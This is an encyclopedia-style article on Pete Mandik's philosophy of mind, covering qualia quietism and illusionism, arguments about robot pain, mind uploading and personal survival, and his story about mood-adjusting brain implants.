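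A realist can try to explain what phenomenal properties are by asking people to look inward and notice properties like *that*, but an illusionist can't, because illusionists think there are no such properties to point to. The illusionist could instead say that phenomenal properties are whatever realists are talking about, but realists may not all be talking about the same thing.

Frankish had discussed how a brain could come to represent phenomenal properties if nothing has them. Mandik instead asks illusionists to say what the supposed illusion represents, without using another word from the circle. He calls this the articulation challenge. A theory of content might explain how a mental state comes to represent cows and not horses, but someone first has to say that it represents cows.

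Moderate physicalists say that phenomenal properties are real but not ineffable or private. Frankish had challenged them to say what is left without those features, and doubted that they could. Mandik's challenge is harder for Frankish to dismiss because Frankish had relied on such a similar one.

Some philosophers would say there are more ways out of the circle than Mandik allows. Niikawa's *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness* lists several, including thought experiments about zombies, which are imaginary duplicates of people that lack phenomenal consciousness. One could define phenomenal properties as whatever a zombie would be missing. But people who don't already understand "phenomenal" may not know what to leave out when they imagine the zombie.

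Frankish did use some words from outside the circle, at times describing phenomenal properties as anomalous or magical. Mandik responded that these words make the content clearer but make it doubtful that there is an illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Anyone can draw it, and many people who see it will have the same false impression. By contrast, if George thinks his keys are in his briefcase when he left them on his desk, he has a mistaken belief but is not under an illusion. The many people who think Columbus was the first European to reach the Americas are not under an illusion either, because no simple figure or scenario reliably makes people think so.

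Mandik questions whether experiences reliably seem magical to people. A ball that vanishes from under a cup seems magical even to people who know it is a trick. By contrast, Mandik says that his own experience of seeing green doesn't seem to him to break any law of nature. Some people find it mysterious that brain activity could produce a vivid blue, but he thinks it takes a good deal of philosophy to find it so.

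Frankish holds that the illusion of phenomenal properties, like a visual illusion, persists after people stop believing in it. Mandik asks whether people who have never read any philosophy have the illusion in the first place, and its persistence in those who do have it doesn't answer that. Neither man can settle the question by introspection, since both are philosophers, and Mandik's paper includes no survey of anyone else.

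Mandik considered calling his position meta-illusionism. He took the idea from Georges Rey's "meta-atheism," the view that nobody really believes in God, whatever they say. A meta-illusionist would hold that illusionists are under the illusion that people are under an illusion about phenomenal properties. But Mandik had just defended the rule that an illusion must be systematic, and a mistake by a few philosophers isn't systematic enough. He preferred "qualia quietism," the view that "qualia" and its synonyms have so little content that affirming or denying the existence of qualia is uninformative, and he answers "No comment" when asked what realists affirm and illusionists deny.

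### The manifesto and the Kantian objection

Mandik returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Qualia Quietism Manifesto*, in his newsletter. According to Closer To Truth, which quotes it at length, he had become dissatisfied with the 2016 definition because it made him sound as if he thought the word "qualia" was "magically meaning-repellent" and had no meaning at all. He offered a cumulative case for quietism instead of a single proof.

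The case from chaos is that philosophers use "qualia" for very different things. Some mean properties of experiences, some the experiences themselves, and others the things experienced. The case from circularity extends the 2016 argument from illusionists to everyone who uses the terms. The first case suggests that "qualia" has too many meanings and the second that it has too few, but both can be right if the circular definitions give so little guidance that each philosopher fills in the meaning differently.

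The argument from alternatives is that researchers can ask more precise questions without the word. For example, they can ask whether a person who sees red is ever aware of properties of the seeing, or only of properties of red objects. They can also ask whether the representation of red is more like a picture or a sentence, and whether only a living organism could see red.

Mandik also wrote, "I'm not a physicalist." He added that a quietist could be one, and that he could probably defend quietism even as a dualist. His earlier work was different. *Type-Q Materialism*, which he wrote with Weisberg, criticized the "neo-dualists" in 2008, and a talk he gave three times in 2010 and 2011 was subtitled *A Case For Physicalism Without Gaps*. It is therefore accurate to call him a physicalist when describing that work, but not his position in 2025, though he didn't become a dualist either.

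*Kanting qualia*, from the philosophy newsletter Doubtology, tries to rescue phenomenal properties using Immanuel Kant's distinction between things as they appear to people (phenomena) and things as they are in themselves (noumena). It treats phenomenal properties as properties of the world as it appears to someone, which don't have to be private, ineffable or nonphysical. It argues that a being to whom nothing appeared couldn't tell a tomato from a potato except by luck, so it couldn't behave just like a person. An illusionist about these properties would, on this view, come close to saying that the world doesn't appear to people the way it appears to them.

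The newsletter also attributes the chaos to how hard it can be to tell whether a property belongs to an experience or to the world. People perceive the world through their experiences, so the two are easier to confuse than a map and a city.

Mandik replied that "appear" has two meanings. In the doxastic sense, something appears a certain way to someone who is inclined to believe it is that way. He argued that this is the sense in which it is hardest to doubt that things appear to people, because doubting is itself a matter of belief. But it isn't what realists wanted from qualia. If "appear" also has a phenomenal sense, realists still have to explain it. Mandik also denied that the contrast with noumena helps, because Kant defines noumena as whatever lies beyond appearances. In a passage that Doubtology's *Qualifying Qualia* quotes, he compares this to learning that zorbs "aren't blorbs."

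Doubtology answered that phenomenal appearances are perceptual. Visual content is something like a picture, and animals could probably perceive before they had beliefs. The lines in the Müller-Lyer figure also keep looking unequal to people who know they are equal. Mandik could say that these people are still inclined to believe the lines are unequal, and that their knowledge overrides the inclination. The two sides have a real disagreement about whether an inclination can account for everything about how the lines look, and they can state it without the word "qualia."

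The exchange also brought their positions closer together. Doubtology ended by allowing that the Kantian account might have dispensed with "qualia" as such, while keeping an untraditional realism about appearances. One reader of Doubtology agreed with Mandik that the vocabulary was hopeless, but worried that quietists would throw out the puzzling facts that had led people to invent it. Mandik's list of alternatives partly answers this worry. It includes the question of whether seeing red enables a person to have justified beliefs that nobody else could have, which is very close to the puzzle about Mary that he had worked on in 2009.

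## Robots, mind uploading and personal survival

Mandik was already thinking about robots as a graduate student. In October 1996 he gave a talk at Washington University called *The Tale of Roboto and Homunculo: A Psychophysicalist Puzzle*, and in 1997 he contributed a short piece, "Androids will not dream…", to the magazine *21C*. For the next decade, the machines in his work were mostly the simulated creatures and the Lego robot that he used to study representation. According to his CV, he turned to more speculative cases in talks from 2014 to 2017. He spoke about mind uploading at the University of Texas at Arlington and at an all-night philosophy event at the French Embassy in New York, about robot pain in Glasgow, and about surviving "the singularity" at Montclair State University. The singularity is a hypothetical time when technology changes too fast for people to predict what comes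 next.

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's brain organization into a computer that then runs it. In 2015, Mandik reviewed *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection of essays on the subject, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He separated the question of whether the resulting machine would be conscious from the question of whether the original person would survive as that machine. He thought both were largely old questions in a new setting.

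### Robot pain

In *Robot Pain* (2017), Mandik began with practical reasons to ask whether a machine could be conscious of pain. Researchers could spare animals and people by running painful experiments on robots instead, but only if the robots didn't suffer too. Engineers who want a robot to protect itself from damage might give it pain without meaning to. Some people might even buy a robot that feels pain in order to torture it. Mandik used "robot" to include AI programs and uploads.

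A robot that limps and complains about its ankle shows the outward signs of pain. Mandik asked whether it could also have pain as it appears to the one in pain, a description that avoids the word "qualia." He thought the best argument on each side came from a thought experiment.

The case against robot pain adapts John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and using an English rulebook to answer strings of Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Defenders of AI answer that the whole system, including the rulebook, runs the program and may understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Searle replies that he could memorize the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

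In Mandik's version, Searle takes drugs that leave him awake but unable to feel pain. He memorizes a program for acting hurt, watches what people do to his body, and winces and complains at the right moments. The argument runs:

1. If robots can feel pain, there is some program that would put Searle in pain just because he was running it.
2. Searle could run any program without its seeming to him that he was in pain.
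3. If it doesn't seem to someone that they are in pain, they aren't in pain.
4. So no program would put Searle in pain in this way, and robots can't feel pain.

The case for robot pain imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips. Mandik notes that the idea is best known from the philosopher David Chalmers, but that versions of it go back at least to 1973. Each chip affects its neighbors, and responds to them, just as the old neuron did. The surgeons start with "NaturalPete" and end with "RobotPete," whose chips differ chemically from neurons but interact in the same pattern. This argument has a similar structure:

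1. If a thing would feel pain because it shares a human's pattern of causes and effects, robots can feel pain.
2. Pete could go through all the replacements without its ever ceasing, because of them, to seem to him that he was in pain.
3. If it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain.
4. So RobotPete feels pain, and robots can feel pain.

The surgeons have to work gradually because a finished robot would give other people only outward evidence. Someone who imagines being Pete can instead ask how things would seem from the inside.

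Mandik focused on the third step of each argument. Searle's argument requires that every pain seem like pain to the person who has it, which rules out unconscious pains. The argument about Pete requires the converse, that anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory gives a reason to reject the first requirement and accept the second. On this theory, the numbed Searle could have a pain without the thought that would make it conscious. Rosenthal also counts the thought alone as a conscious pain, so seeming to be in pain is enough for being in pain.

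Mandik concluded only that someone who accepts this theory can coherently prefer the argument for robot pain, and he saw no equally coherent way to prefer Searle's. He said this conclusion fell far short of proving that robots can feel pain. It also relies on a version of the theory that he had criticized in *Beware of the Unicorn*.

The second step of the argument about Pete is also less secure than Mandik suggests. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) compared gradual replacement to a form of Alzheimer's disease that the patient could never detect. People with Alzheimer's notice their losses when they fail at familiar tasks, but the chips would keep doing the tasks, so the person might lose consciousness bit by bit without failing at any of them. A higher-order theorist can reply that for something to seem painful is just to have a certain thought, and that Pete would keep the thought.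 But this reply assumes that chips can support thoughts, which Searle denied.

In the 2017 chapter, Mandik said that the computers of the time evidently felt no pain, and that most believers in AI would agree, because those computers showed none of the outward signs of it. His reason wouldn't apply to a program that talks convincingly about being in pain, since such talk is one of those signs.

### Copies of a person and copies of a novel

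Even if a robot or an upload could be conscious, it might be someone new. In *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, Mandik (2015) asked readers to imagine a scan that destroys a brain while recording it down to its molecules. A computer then uses the record to simulate the brain and control a robotic or virtual body, and the result talks and acts exactly as the original person would.

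The main reason to think the person has died is that the machine seems to be a mere copy. This is clearest if the scan leaves the brain intact, because the person then still exists alongside the machine. Technicians could also use one scan to run several robots in different places. The robots would go on to have different lives, so they seem to be several people.

Mandik thought the best reply relied on the difference between a novel and its printed copies. Publishers have printed thousands of copies of William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, but they are all copies of one novel. Printing another thousand wouldn't copy the story in the way a plagiarist does. If a person is more like the story than the paper, one person could survive in many machines, and uploading would be no more mysterious than Gibson emailing a manuscript to a publisher.

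To make this plausible, Mandik pointed out that much of mental life is abstract. Someone can think that a dog is chasing a cat without thinking of any particular dog, or want a sloop without wanting any particular one. What it is like to see a red patch may be exactly the same on two occasions. These examples give the argument only limited support, because a thought about no particular dog can still be a particular event in a particular head. Also, the printed copies of *Neuromancer* all contain the same story, while two uploads of one person could soon have different memories and plans.

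Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that two uploads with different lives are not identical, because identical things must have all the same properties. To say that both are the same person, one must either give up that principle or treat a person as a type, like a story, of which each upload is only an instance.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raised a different objection in 2014, that the view of people as abstract "violates deep intuitions" about what people are. Mandik replied that he saw little reason to trust such intuitions without some independent way to check them. That is reasonable, but the copy objection also depends heavily on how things seem, and Mandik considered it just as compelling as the case for uploading. If unchecked intuitions count for little, the copy objection should lose some of its force too.

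Schneider gave a better argument in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, a 2018 chapter she wrote with Mandik. She argued that a program, like an equation, is abstract, so it has no location, never changes and causes nothing. Minds change and cause things, so a mind could at most be a particular running of a program. This is a problem for anyone who says the mind is literally a program. Mandik's 2015 argument may need only a weaker claim, since he called stories abstract only in the sense that they can outlast any particular paper and ink. He gave a talk called *On Being Abstract* in May 2019 and was working on a book chapter with the same title in June 2020.

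### Betting on survival

Mandik suspected that neither side could win this debate, though he didn't try to prove it. He looked instead at what happens to people who hold each view. He took the idea from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which radiation from colliding neutron stars is about to kill all life on Earth. People who live as software offer to upload those who still have biological bodies. The biological people refuse because they don't think they would survive the procedure. The radiation then kills them, so the disagreement ends without the uploads having persuaded them.

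Mandik uses the term "metaphysical daring" for a willingness to bet, without knowing, that one would survive a change such as uploading. He began from daring in general, which involves risking an avoidable harm for a gain that one couldn't otherwise get. Daring requires uncertainty, because someone certain of the gain is merely prudent and someone certain of the harm is sacrificing themselves.

The more a successor differs from the original person, the more daring it takes to bet on surviving as that successor. In Mandik's mildest case, a teleporter on Earth scans a man named Jones and takes him apart, and a machine on Mars builds an exact duplicate from new molecules. Mandik compares this to a fax machine with a built-in shredder. It takes more daring to bet on surviving as a computer simulation of one's whole body, and still more if the simulation covers only the brain, or models neurons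 but not their molecules. The most daring bet is on surviving as a program that reconstructs Jones's mind from his Twitter and Facebook posts.

Mandik wanted to say that uploads inherit this daring, but some philosophers deny that an upload would have any beliefs. He therefore defined a quasi-belief as a state that plays the same coarse causal role as a belief. Jones's belief that snow is white helps cause him to say "snow is white," and his upload has some state that does the same. The upload has the quasi-belief whether or not it believes anything. Jones has it too, because every belief plays the causal role that defines the matching quasi-belief. On some versions of functionalism, beliefs and quasi-beliefs are the same thing.

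Suppose Mary thinks she can survive through backups and Bob thinks he can't. Mary stores copies of herself in several places. If something destroys her, a computer can run one of the copies, which will have her quasi-beliefs and go on making backups. Bob makes no backups, so a single accident could destroy him and leave no copy with his caution. Mary's attitude therefore spreads, as a gene does if it leads animals to have more offspring.

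People who are more daring about what counts as survival need less storage. Mandik cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of 10⁴⁵ bits for a complete physical record of a human body and 10¹⁵ bits for a coarser record of a brain. Martine Rothblatt, an advocate of digital immortality, thought a file of someone's personality, memories and values would need only a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. If three people each had room for 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, one who thinks survival requires the complete body record couldn't store even one copy, and would need more than 10²⁹ times as much space. One who would settle for the brain record could store 8 copies, and one who would settle for the personality file could store 1,000.

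Mandik supported this with artificial-life experiments by other researchers. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs competed for computer memory, and smaller programs evolved. Some were parasites that used other programs' copying instructions. Smaller organisms also evolved in Hiroki Sayama's simulations, which had no parasites.

But a small backup helps Mary's attitude spread only if it preserves that attitude. If she never posted about backups, a program built from her posts might not share her attitude toward them. People also pick up views about survival from parents, friends and books, so Bob's caution could persist after his death even if he is never copied.

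### Whether anyone has a reason to upload

Mandik accepted that the daring could be wrong about surviving even if they leave more successors, and said it was a further question whether this evolutionary advantage could give anyone a rational basis for believing they would survive. To show that a living person could reasonably favor uploading, he listed things people already care about beyond their own survival, including the future of their biological or adopted children, their intellectual work, their species, living things in general, and a team they support.

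The list shows that someone could reasonably be glad to have digital successors, but not that they should let a machine destroy their brain to get them. An author can care about a book's future without dying to publish it. A parent might die to save a child, but the child already exists and needs help, whereas the digital successor doesn't exist yet. If a scan that spared the brain were available, it would provide the same successors with much less sacrifice. Mandik concluded only that the analogies make the upload optimist's values intelligible, and in that sense rational.

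Agar argued against the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that uploading would be imprudent. Kurzweil expects people to move their minds into computers and become vastly more intelligent. Agar modeled his argument on Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because of what one could win or lose. If Kurzweil is right that computers can think, a person who uploads gains enormous powers. If Searle is right that they can't, uploading kills the person and leaves an unconscious machine in their place. A person who refuses to upload lives either way, with whatever improvements a biological brain allows. Agar thought that even someone who is 80 percent confident that Kurzweil is right should refuse.

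Whether that follows depends on how much better the uploaded life would be. If the life one keeps by refusing is worth 1 and death is worth 0, an 80 percent chance of success makes uploading the better bet when the uploaded life is worth more than 1.25. That is a modest requirement if Kurzweil is right about the benefits. But Agar's example leaves out the copy objection. Someone who also sees only a 50 percent chance that a conscious upload would be them would put their chance of surviving at 40 percent, so the uploaded life would have to be worth more than 2.5.

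Agar argued that the benefits of uploading would seem smaller to people deciding whether to do it than Kurzweil suggests. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payoff is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Safer treatments might similarly give people much of what they want, such as long lives and better memories. A vastly more intelligent upload might also no longer care about the person's children. Agar expected those treatments to arrive before uploading, but he allowed that if they didn't, uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness, who has little to lose.

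In his review of *Intelligence Unbound*, which includes a later version of Agar's wager, Mandik doubted that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging, would follow this advice. He thought their values might lead them to weigh the costs and benefits very differently. He also wondered how much "posthumans," the radically altered successors of humans, would care about human intuitions. A society of uploads might function well with standards of identity closer to those for digital files. But this doesn't help someone who has to decide now and wants to know whether they will survive to adopt the new standards.

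Weir's dilemma starts from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. On the intuitive view, whether some future person is you is a deep, all-or-nothing fact that seems to require something like a soul. On the view Parfit preferred, it depends on how far that person's psychology continues yours. There may then be no definite answer, just as there may be no definite answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. Parfit argued that if his view is right, survival itself isn't what matters. Weir objects that transhumanists rely on the intuitive view to explain why people should want to become posthuman, but on Parfit's view to explain how they could.

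Mandik's list avoids the dilemma, because people can value their successors without being them. Weir thinks this kind of answer would appeal to far fewer people. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than leave digital replicas of himself. He adds that anyone who values psychological continuity should want as much of it as possible. This is a difficulty for Mandik's storage argument, because the personality files that would multiply fastest also leave out the most.

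### The chapter with Schneider

In their 2018 chapter, Schneider and Mandik compared metaphysical daring with a more cautious policy, under which people shouldn't replace parts of their brains until someone has confirmed that consciousness would survive. They didn't choose between the two, but thought that a pluralistic society should accommodate both and that people couldn't decide which to adopt on the basis of science alone.

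They also described a "hard problem of AI consciousness." Chalmers's hard problem is to explain why the brain's information processing comes with experience, and it assumes that people have experiences. Schneider and Mandik asked whether a silicon-based AI could have any. Neither found Searle's Chinese room convincing, but they considered the question open. Carbon forms more kinds of compounds than silicon, which is one reason to think it is better suited to life, and they thought it might also be better suited to consciousness. In the worst case, all humans might upload and only other animals would still be conscious.

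Mandik and Schneider suggested that replacing parts of the brain with chips could provide some evidence about whether silicon can support consciousness. If a chip failed to support the consciousness that a brain area had supported, the patient should report a loss or behave oddly, as some people with brain damage do. Years of such failures would suggest that silicon is the wrong material, although scientists might simply have designed the chips badly. Mandik had assumed in *Robot Pain* that chips could reproduce everything that matters in how neurons affect one another, but he and Schneider left that open.

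In the meantime, they thought people should be charitable toward advanced AI systems that might be conscious, because a mistake could mean mistreating beings that can suffer. They also discussed the control problem, which is how to keep an AI more intelligent than humans from pursuing goals that humans can't predict or control. They called it serious and perhaps insurmountable, and urged philosophers to join the computer scientists working on it. In a draft of the chapter, they wrote that the human brain was still more intelligent than any computer, but that critics of AI such as Searle and Dreyfus now had to account for the successes of Google's DeepMind and IBM's Watson.

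### Implants that adjust moods

Mandik's *Sliders* (2023) is a short story for a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* about the forms introspection could take. The narrator, a future version of Mandik, writes back to warn people about a popular app for brain implants. Users see a mood on a scale and change it by moving a marker. Someone at 40 out of 100 on the scale from sad to happy can move up to 60, and an employee about to ask for a raise can set their courage to 67.

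In trials on prisoners, some turn their pleasure up to the maximum and die. Another turns up his willpower, decides on a whim to walk across North America, and walks until his feet are gone and he bleeds to death. In response, the developers make the implants report to companies and governments, so people who wanted more control over their minds end up with less. After the app goes on sale, groups of users push one another to greater extremes and turn down the remorse that might have stopped them. Murders follow, and then society collapses.

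In *Metaphysical Daring*, the people most willing to alter themselves leave the most successors, but in the story *Sliders* many of them die. The story shows that the earlier argument depends on a kind of daring that leads people to make backups, though it can't show which outcome is more likely.

The narrator concludes that knowing one's own mind makes sense only together with being able to control it, since natural selection wouldn't favor self-knowledge that had no effect on behavior. The narrator compares people's curiosity about their own minds to their taste for sugar, which was useful when sugar was scarce but can be harmful when it is plentiful. The narrator also concludes that people can already improve their introspection through meditation, which offers many of the app's benefits. The narrator thinks meditation is safer mainly because it is so difficult.
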